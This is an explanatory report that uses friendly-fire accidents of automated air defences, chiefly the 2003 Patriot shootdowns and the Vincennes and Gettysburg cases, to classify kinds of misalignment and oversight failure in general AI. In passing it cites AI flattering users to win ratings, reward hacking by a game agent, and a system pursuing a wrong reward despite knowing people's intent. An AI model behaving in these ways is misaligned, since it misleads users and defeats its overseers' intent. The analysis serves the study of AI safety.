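# What failures of autonomous weapons show about misalignment in general AI

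## What is an autonomous weapon, and what would make its failure a case of misalignment?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, chiefly to defend ships and bases against missiles that arrive too fast for a person to handle one at a time. Some forces now also use armed drones that search for targets on their own. A few of these weapons have hit the wrong targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for instance, the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18. Soldiers call such mistaken attacks on their own or allied forces fratricide.

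AI safety researchers have a similar-sounding worry about general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines as AI "that can perform a wide variety of tasks". They fear that such a system will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its designers or users intended. Misalignment is narrower than failure. A translation program that garbles a sentence has failed, but it isn't misaligned, because it was still doing the task it was built for. A program is misaligned if it flatters its users because flattery earned high ratings in training.

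The same distinction applies to weapon accidents. A pilot's death shows that something went wrong, but the cause could be a bad rule written by the weapon's makers or interference picked up by a radar. These two explanations have very different implications for general AI.

### From detection to firing

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's steps from detecting an object to intercepting it. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or as a ballistic missile, which climbs and then falls on its target. The crew add any information they have from outside the system. The next step is to determine whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement, the orders that state when a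 unit may shoot, allow an attack. A person or the computer then decides whether to fire. Once launched, the interceptor steers itself to the target, but an operator can still abort it in flight.

Patriot has two operating modes, which use the same radar and missile but differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

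One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's control logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer fought the battle largely by itself, which was a reasonable choice for the opening minutes of a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more cluttered and mistaking one object for another is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step, so crews turned the mode on. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it is under way.

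*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of operation by the human's role. In semi-autonomous operation, with a human "in the loop", the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. In supervised operation, with a human "on the loop", it carries on unless a person intervenes. In fully autonomous operation, with the human "out of the loop", nobody can watch the machine and correct it in time. A household thermostat runs this way while its owner is away, since the owner finds out whether it worked only after coming home. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is semi-autonomous in this sense, and its automatic mode is supervised.

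These labels matter because they indicate how long a failure can continue. Scharre measures a system's damage potential by the hazard of its task and the time between the start of a failure and its correction. A person in the loop can refuse to authorize the next shot. A supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it and act while the weapon keeps operating. With no supervisor, a weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

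An operating mode describes what a person can do, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will do it. Hawley argues from experience that when a crew lacks the training to question an automated system, the system is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

### Which weapons fall where

The best-known official definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition explicitly includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track, rank and home in on targets by itself, but it is intended to engage only those that an operator has selected.

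| Weapon | How it comes to attack a particular target | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | The computer classifies; an operator authorises the shot | In the loop |
| Patriot, automatic | The computer fires unless an operator halts it | Supervised |
| Close-in gun (a radar-directed gun that shoots at missiles in their last seconds of flight) | On its automatic setting, the computer fires unless the crew halts it | Supervised |
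| Loitering munition (an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself in hitting a target) with an operator on a video link | The operator picks the target; the drone may steer itself in | In the loop |
| Loitering munition that searches alone | Onboard software picks the target | Fully autonomous, or supervised if someone can still call it off |
| Decision-support system (software that proposes or ranks targets) | People approve a target and other weapons attack it | In the loop |

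The boundaries between these categories are less clear than in the table. "Fire and forget" missiles find their target with their own seeker after launch. The Department of Defense classes them as semi-autonomous provided that the crew's tactics and procedures make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous with one crew and close to autonomous with another. For a weapon to count as semi-autonomous, the operator must also choose a specific target or group of targets, not just a type. The directive counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a selected group, but not a particular model of tank. A drone ordered to hit any tank of that model in a valley is therefore choosing its own targets.

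Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, objected in an interview with the Future of Life Institute that nobody really knows what "select" means in the American definition, or whether it differs from "detect". Her objection has some merit for machines that do both within a fraction of a second, and it is part of a longer dispute. Scharre, in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, found much confusion about the subject at the first United Nations talks in 2014, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still describes a lack of agreement.

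Definitions also explain why experts disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist. Scharre wrote in 2016 that they generally did not. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development", and *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, concludes that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", in which the weapon itself does everything. Yet *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that the usual definition includes mundane systems that are decades old. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count supervised defences. This report counts them because they fire based on their own identification of targets and have the longest history of accidents.

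American policy exempts those defences from the extra senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass, as long as they are supervised, protect a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, and target equipment rather than people. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a commander can meet the requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

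### Four kinds of failure

Scharre says an autonomous system fails whenever it stops behaving as its operator intended. This definition suits a safety officer, who has to stop the system whatever the reason, but it is too broad for this report because it would make every fratricide a case of misalignment. The Department of Defense defines failure as, among other things, an inability "to perform as intended or designed". Intention and design are different standards, since a weapon can perform exactly as designed and still not do what anyone intended.

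Whether an autonomous weapon's failure is a case of misalignment depends largely on its cause, as an invented incident illustrates. An air-defence battery guards a port. One night a friendly transport aircraft comes in from the sea and drops steeply towards an airfield behind the docks. The battery, in automatic mode, shoots it down. The operator had twelve seconds to stop the launch but did nothing.

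Suppose the engineers had written a rule that anything falling towards the port faster than a certain rate is a missile, and that the radar measured the aircraft's descent correctly and the software applied the rule correctly. This is a **specification failure**. A specification is whatever designers use to tell a system what they want, whether rules, criteria, training data or a reward. These engineers wanted the battery to shoot at hostile missiles, but they gave it a measurable stand-in, or proxy, that the aircraft happened to match. Even a perfect radar would not have helped, because the aircraft would still have matched the rule.

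Now suppose nobody wrote such a rule. The battery's controller learned its behaviour in simulation, where it gained points for destroying missiles and lost points for hitting friendly aircraft. This scoring matched what its makers wanted. But in the simulations every missile came from the sea and every friendly aircraft came from inland, so a controller could get a perfect score by attacking whatever came from the sea. On the night in question it tracked the aircraft smoothly, chose the best-placed launcher and held a second missile in reserve. This kind of failure is called **goal misgeneralisation**, in which a learned system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions even though its training signal was right.

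In a third version, the battery had a sound rule that also required an IFF check (identification friend or foe, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically). The aircraft answered, but interference garbled the reply and the battery treated it as an enemy. The system **failed at the right goal**. It was built to spare friendly aircraft and would have spared this one if the signal had been clear.

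Alternatively, the designers knew that steep descents were ambiguous and left the decision to a person. The display marked the track as doubtful, as it should have, and gave the operator time to halt the launch. But the operator's unit had taught its crews that the machine was always right, and a commander had left the battery in automatic mode on a night when nobody expected missiles. This is an **oversight failure**, because the people whose job was to correct the system did not do so.

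Only specification failure and goal misgeneralisation are misalignment in the sense used here. A hand-written rule has no goals, so for older weapons, saying that a battery "pursues" the wrong goal means only that it reliably acts on a criterion other than the one people had in mind. The comparison with general AI depends on how the two criteria come to differ, so it does not require the battery to have an inner life.

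In a learned system, it can be hard to tell a wrong goal from a failure to achieve the right one, since both may appear only under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training. A practical test is to present the controller with an aircraft that is clearly identifiable as one it should not attack. Firing anyway would indicate that it learned the wrong goal, while holding fire would indicate that the original problem was recognition.

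Real accidents seldom have a single cause. The operator in the port let the twelve seconds pass in every version, but that was the main fault only in the last. It helps to ask whether a different rule, different training scenarios, a better receiver, or a better-prepared crew would have saved the aircraft. Sometimes more than one of these would have, and the accident then belongs in more than one category. Often there is too little public information to tell. A report that a drone struck a bus is consistent with all four categories if it doesn't include what the software registered or what the operator ordered.

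*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides AI failures differently, into three kinds. In failures of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In failures of specification, the system pursues a goal subtly different from the one its designer or operator intended. In failures of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. One of the brief's invented examples of poor robustness is a missile-defence system that mistakes a strange glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors, which Chinese commanders then take for an attack. An invented example of a specification failure is power-station software that chases high prices until the turbines break, because its algorithm does not account for wear.

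The CSET scheme is good for policymakers, but it blurs two distinctions that matter here. The port controller that learned the wrong goal would fit equally well under robustness, because unfamiliar conditions exposed the fault, and under specification, because the system pursued the wrong goal. Assurance concerns whether people can control a system, but in the last version of the port incident, people could have controlled the system and did not.

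### When a weapon failure is evidence about general AI

Even a correctly classified weapon failure is evidence about general AI only to the extent that its cause passes three tests: it also operates in general AI, it still operates when behaviour is learned instead of programmed, and it does not disappear as capability grows.

The first test rules out arguments based only on resemblance. A garbled reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal can get an aircraft shot down, but a system that writes software has no IFF receiver, so this cause of failure doesn't apply to it. The use of a proxy is relevant to general AI, because its developers also have to substitute something measurable for what they want.

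The next test is whether the failure could also occur in a system that learned its behaviour. Scharre wrote that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do". That describes a machine running on rules that engineers wrote, but the developers of a large learned system choose data and a reward, and training produces the behaviour. We can therefore learn little about such a system from a mistyped threshold in a firing rule. Its developers still face the difficulty of specifying what they want, but in the reward rather than in a rule. As an example, Arnold and Toner mention a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire to earn points.

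The test of capability is the hardest to apply because it requires a forecast of whether a more capable system would fail in the same way. Scharre attributed many machine errors to brittleness, meaning that a system fails badly in situations its programmers did not foresee because it has no common sense to fall back on. He allowed in a footnote that a future general AI might take in the wider context and adapt. If so, many weapon accidents are evidence only about crude machines, because a more capable controller would have recognised a transport aircraft. But a system with the wrong reward could know what people meant and still pursue the reward. Greater capability in the machine also does not make its human supervisors more attentive. Hawley considers people very poor at long, uneventful supervision, and a machine that errs less often gives them less practice at catching its errors.

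If a cause passes the test only in part, the accident is correspondingly weaker evidence about general AI. An accident whose cause fails completely has no bearing on general AI, so it is no reason for reassurance. General AI may be more or less dangerous for other reasons.

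## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the soldiers at the controls believed they were firing at a missile because their computer had put a missile symbol on the screen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, explains in the public summary of a classified inquiry that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. Its role was to shoot down ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

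Because no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. The crews did not think they were shooting at aircraft, so an order never to do so would probably not have saved either jet.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. Late on 22 March (early on 23 March local time), two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery detected it. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got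 no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both airmen.

The symbol appeared because the Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which included a flight profile and a lack of response to IFF queries. According to McCarthy's MIT thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), the Tornado was making a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought that they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. This part of the accident was a specification failure, because the criteria used a steep descent and a silent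 transponder to identify hostile missiles, and a friendly aircraft also had these characteristics.

A working transponder would have prevented the classification. Coalition forces used two kinds of IFF, an encrypted one called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's apparently was not. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The board concluded that the power supply had most likely failed, a fault that the cockpit might not have displayed. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission. Mode 1 could have identified the aircraft instead, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. Even with the codes, a power failure might have disabled the Tornado's Mode 1 as well.

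The crew could not easily ask anyone else because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as "operating autonomously", meaning that it was working apart from other units, not that the machine was acting without its crew. McCarthy judges that the relay was too slow for anyone to identify a track within a minute. The crew probably lacked the codes because headquarters normally sends them over a data link, which the battery did not have. But well before the accident, headquarters could have told the crew by voice to narrow the missile criteria, and the crew could have entered the new criteria by hand.

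The crew's IFF query wasn't much of an independent check on the computer. Under the computer's criteria, silence was already a sign of a missile, and the silence the crew heard when they queried the track was probably a second effect of the same broken transponder.

The misclassification also meant the crew were allowed to fire. Even under "weapons hold", the strictest of three levels of restriction on Patriot units, a unit may shoot in self-defence (UPI, 2003). Once the screen showed a missile heading for the battery, the self-defence rules applied. The British board found that the crew had followed those rules, but that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

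Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. UPI reported on a simulation, presented in 1995, in which waiting 60 seconds before firing cut the likelihood of fratricide by 86% without letting any more hostile aircraft through. That result only partly applies here, because the simulated intruders were aircraft, whereas this crew thought a missile would reach them in little more than a minute.

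The board listed eight contributory factors, including approach procedures that did not account for where the Patriot batteries were. The accident fits three of the four categories used for the invented port incident, since narrower criteria, a working transponder or a crew with better training and information could each have saved the aircraft. The fourth, goal misgeneralisation, doesn't apply because people had written the criteria and the system had learned nothing.

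### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot responded by firing an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003). The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who was with the battery, recalled in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that everyone there thought they were under Iraqi mortar attack.

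It is unclear how close the Patriot came to firing. The Washington Post reported, according to UPI, that the crew had taken cover from artillery and left the battery in automatic mode. If so, no one was supervising the weapon in a mode meant to be supervised. A spokesman for U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, said that everyone involved had acted according to their training, which is plausible but not very reassuring.

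The F-16's instruments warned of a radar, and the pilot wrongly concluded that it belonged to an enemy. Patriot's software did not cause this mistake. Under threat, the pilot relied on a proxy that could also indicate a friendly radar, much as the Tornado's descent had resembled a missile's. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a human would have made the right decision in the other two cases.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

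Some Patriot crews already knew that their screens could be wrong. CBS News quotes an Army report that batteries in various parts of the region were detecting "spurious" ballistic missiles. Some of these tracks were friendly aircraft and others were nothing, and the computers usually corrected the errors without help. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes soldiers at a command post in Kuwait, before the invasion, watching what looked like an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told the news crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

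After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, crews kept the batteries in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby. The computer could still classify tracks, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another pilot were flying F/A-18s near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery in the area reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading towards the battery. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile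 was real.

The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to be prepared. But they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, and the first available launcher fired. Riggs's sources said the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but two interceptors launched before anyone could check, and White was killed.

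In semi-automatic mode, an operator still has to authorise the shot after a launcher is readied. In automatic mode, with a hostile track on the screen, readying the launcher removes the last obstacle to firing. The standby rule had therefore made the launcher switch work as a trigger, but the order to use it still sounded like an order to get ready.

The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Two batteries of the same type that track the same aircraft can make the same mistake, and the command centre was working partly from their reports. A single cause could therefore have misled all three, which is much more likely than three independent errors.

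Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. Hawley says there was no missile, only a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. When the interceptor neared the predicted position, its seeker searched for a missile and found White's aircraft instead. Central Command's summary says that the operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, but doesn't explain how. If Hawley is right, the system had the right goal but failed because interference corrupted its data. If Central Command is right, the classification criteria may have been at fault, as they were with the Tornado.

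Sources also disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. A 2019 report from the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found that the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny" of the information available. In Hawley's account, the operator had nothing to approve. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command as saying that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that two missiles were launched. This fits Hawley's account better, since it mentions no separate decision to fire. The evidence to settle the question may not exist, because according to Riggs none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

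### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

Commanders had to improvise with the launchers because the automatic mode gave them few other ways to intervene. Hawley traces this limitation to the mode's origin in Safeguard, whose designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the system would operate only during a nuclear attack.

Hawley says Patriot had an automatic mode partly because the technology was available and partly because a mostly automatic defence might have been useful in some Cold War situations. He took part in studies of the system before the Army fielded it, and their early results suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The rules were too brittle for that job because they had to put each track in one class or another, and a person had to notice when neither class fit.

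The 1991 Gulf War gave the Army great confidence in the Patriot's automatic mode. Patriots shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, though Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls. UPI offers another explanation for this record, citing published reports that Patriot units spent the war on "weapons hold" and so could fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Strict orders may therefore have done more than accurate classification to prevent accidents.

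The evidence for the Safeguard connection is thin because it rests on one engineer's remark. The connection also explains the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew that had about a minute to decide and then launched the missile, so the automatic firing logic probably did not kill the British airmen. The more important fault in their case was in the classification, which crews rely on in either mode.

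### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board examined all three incidents together. It warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes, but it identified three general shortfalls.

One cause was poor identification of friendly aircraft. Mode 4, the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. An Army briefing also cited the "low reliability" of electronic identification, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A 1988 exercise reported by UPI shows how much the batteries depended on IFF. They "fired on" friendly aircraft that strayed into their zones half the time when IFF and radio were jammed, but only 6% of the time once IFF was restored.

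The board also found that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not share a common picture of the sky. The communication links and software for exchanging data and matching one radar's tracks with another's were inadequate, but people tended to assume that both were done routinely. A battery's closest connection was with its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak, as in the Tornado case.

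The remaining shortfall was in Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks, so firing was largely automatic and operators learned to trust the computer. Instead, they had only nine engagements with ballistic missiles in thirty days, while many friendly aircraft were flying. The board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1.

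Better equipment could in principle have fixed the problems with IFF and communications, but the mismatch in operating philosophy could cause harm even when all the equipment worked. It is a case of distribution shift in a hand-programmed system. The policy of trusting the computer might have been sensible in the war the Army expected, but it became dangerous, with no change to the computer, because the Army fought a different kind of war.

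### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

Because of that ratio, a very low error rate per flight still meant a high error rate per engagement. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) counts 41,404 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) over the thirty days. Patriots wrongly engaged two of these aircraft, an error rate of about 0.005%. But American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements during the war, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Nine were against Iraqi missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were wrong.

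Both percentages are correct. The 0.005% is the chance that a given friendly flight ended with a Patriot shooting it down. The 18% is the chance that a given Patriot engagement was against a friend. Unlike the error rate per flight, the share of wrong engagements depends on the base rate, meaning how common real targets are among everything the system sees. Suppose that there are N friendly sorties, that the error rate per sortie is e, and that Patriots engage M real missiles. The share of engagements that are wrong is then

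Ne / (Ne + M).

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If Iraq had fired far more missiles while the friendly traffic and the error rate stayed the same, the batteries would have shot down about as many friendly aircraft, but these would have made up a smaller share of all engagements.

| Real missiles engaged | Wrong engagements | Total engagements | Share that were wrong |
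|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 11 | 18% |
| 90 | 2 | 92 | 2% |
| 900 | 2 | 902 | 0.2% |

If the batteries had faced 900 missiles, the same computer would have looked about eighty times more trustworthy to anyone who judged it by its engagements. But other conditions would not have stayed constant, and crews under heavy attack might have fired sooner and made more mistakes.

The formula also shows that a system is hard to make reliable when real targets are rare. With only nine missiles, the error rate per sortie would have had to fall by a factor of 22, to about one in 455,000, for just 1% of engagements to be wrong. Reducing the number of doubtful tracks at which the system may fire could be easier than improving the classifier that much. The Defense Science Board suggested something similar when it called for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

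Sorties are only a rough unit for this calculation, because one flight could give a Patriot many opportunities to make a mistake or none. Fighters flew about half of the sorties in the Air Force's count. Tankers and transport aircraft flew another 40%, and some of them may never have come near a battery. The count also leaves out special forces and Army helicopters. Counting only the fighters doubles the error rate to 0.01%. The Defense Science Board preferred to count each occasion on which a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft, and it put the number of those in the millions. Two errors in two million observations would be a rate of 0.0001%. If Hawley is right that the F/A-18 engagement began with a false track, the number of flights is the wrong basis for that error, because interference can produce a track where there is no aircraft.

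None of these changes affects the 18%, but that figure is based on only two accidents. With one fewer, it would have been 10%.

The engagements also include only the errors that nobody caught. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. Iraq fired few real missiles by comparison. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* counts nine that Patriots destroyed and six that they ignored because of where they were going to land. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because several batteries could see the same missile. But if Riggs is right, a missile symbol on a Patriot screen may well have been more likely to be false than real, even though the Army had taught its crews to trust it.

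### Were the crews to blame?

Central Command found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British inquiry agreed that the transponder had contributed, but said the missile criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training had too.

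The F/A-18 case caused more disagreement. An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, because it thought the evidence available at the time justified aborting. Hawley, who had warned about the automatic mode in 1992, considered the reprimand unwarranted. He argued that the board was judging with hindsight and that the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do. He doubts they even knew they had engaged an aircraft. The timing supports him. White's father told reporters that the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, which left very little time to discover the mistake and abort. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, although it found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining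 launch status.

There is some evidence that a crew with time to check the flight data could have caught the error. According to Riggs's sources, the screen of another battery about 100 miles to the south showed White's companion, the second F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. That battery had orders to launch, but its officers checked the flight data first and held their fire. The comparison is a little unfair to the crew that fired, though, because they were closer to the front and their screen showed the missile coming down on their own position.

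Others have looked beyond the crews for the causes. Hawley warned in a 2007 report against blaming operators too much, because their uncritical trust in the system came from decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The report quotes the Army's board, which criticised training based on "rote drills" and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation. *Machine Failing* (2024) compares the 2003 fratricides with three other military cases. It gives a central role to the choices that senior procurement officials and defence contractors made about software, but accepts that human error played a part.

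Later findings make it hard to accept that preventing Patriot fratricide was only a matter of discipline. The crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement, and the tactical director's order would have been harmless if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode. In April 2003, before the investigations were complete, Lieutenant General Dan McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces in Iraq, had told reporters that what really reduced the risk of fratricide had "nothing to do with technology" and everything to do with the discipline of units.

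## Have other automatic defences failed in the same way?

Few other accidents with automatic defences repeat the fault in the Tornado case. In 2003 the Patriot computers displayed false missiles and the crews believed them. In 1988 the crew of the U.S. Navy cruiser Vincennes had accurate data but acted on a belief that contradicted it, and they killed 290 people. McKiernan's remark about discipline fits that accident better than it fits the Patriot shootdowns. Other accidents came from broken equipment, a rounding error or a badly timed order. Calling them all "friendly fire" makes them sound much more alike than they are.

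### Vincennes: accurate data and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's combat system, Aegis, could track targets, match them with weapons and run much of the firing sequence by itself, but it was the captain who decided, about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, to fire the two missiles that destroyed it.

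The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had given the crew accurate data, according to *Machine Failing*. Aegis recorded that the airliner was climbing, as airliners do after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might.

The crew had tried to identify the aircraft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1* describes how an officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the captain ordered a turn so sharp that loose objects flew across the bridge.

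The word "descending" has at least four explanations. The Navy and Congress favoured "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread whatever evidence doesn't fit. Later researchers put more weight on overload and the displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so operators had to compare two readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had used similar systems in the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued for a rate-of-change display, once screaming at his boss about it, but didn't get one. Somebody may also have mistaken the airliner's shrinking distance from the ship for a shrinking altitude.

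The remaining explanation involves the computer more directly. The Vincennes had labelled the airliner track 4474, while a nearby frigate, the Sides, had labelled it track 4131. Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy captain who reconstructed the events, concluded that Aegis detected the duplicate, kept 4131, and reassigned 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have got the altitude of that aircraft, which really was descending.

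If Dotterway is right, the finding that the data were accurate is less significant than it seems, because each altitude in the computer was correct for some aircraft, but nothing alerted the crew that a label had moved from one aircraft to another. *Machine Failing* treats this account as possible, not proven. Nobody can now be sure which of the four explanations is correct, but in all of them Aegis had the airliner's altitude right.

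The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, was watching the same track. He thought it had not behaved like a combat aircraft, the U.S. Naval Institute reports, and his specialists read its civilian transponder code at almost the moment Vincennes fired, too late to help. Carlson could be sceptical more easily because his ship was not in the gunfight.

*Machine Failing* argues that the important mistakes came long before the battle. RCA's engineers sent the Navy a requirements document and got only one meeting of a few hours in response, so the people who would use the displays in combat had little influence on them. Sea trials were also unrealistic. Congressional auditors, who had finished their interviews before the accident, found that crews could predict the direction, timing and type of the test attacks. The Navy's 153-page report on the accident mentions the captain more than 70 times but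 never mentions RCA.

A count of names shows whom the investigators asked about, not necessarily who was responsible. But Jaffe complained more than a decade before the accident, which is good evidence that the danger was foreseeable. A rate-of-change display would have helped under three of the four explanations. The exception is that the crew were looking at the wrong aircraft's data, in which case the display would have correctly shown that aircraft descending.

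Neither the Vincennes crew nor the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a quick way to check whether their computer was right about the aircraft. The Vincennes crew would have spared the airliner if they had deferred to their computer, whereas the Patriot crew needed to doubt theirs. In the terms used for the invented port incident, Vincennes was an oversight failure, because Aegis did not choose the target and no firing rule in its software was wrong.

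### Gettysburg: broken identification that the crew thought was working

In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser fired on friendly aircraft by mistake, and this time much of the equipment was faulty. The Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. Early on 22 December its crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each, as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) recounts. The first jet's two aviators ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

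The main electronic systems a ship like the Gettysburg uses to recognise friendly aircraft are identification friend or foe (IFF) and Link 16, a data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been failing for weeks, according to the Air Force Times, and on the night of the shootdown Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of IFF faults, which included out-of-date returns and a failure to display encrypted replies.

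The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system wasn't working, and they thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the investigation attributed the mistake partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

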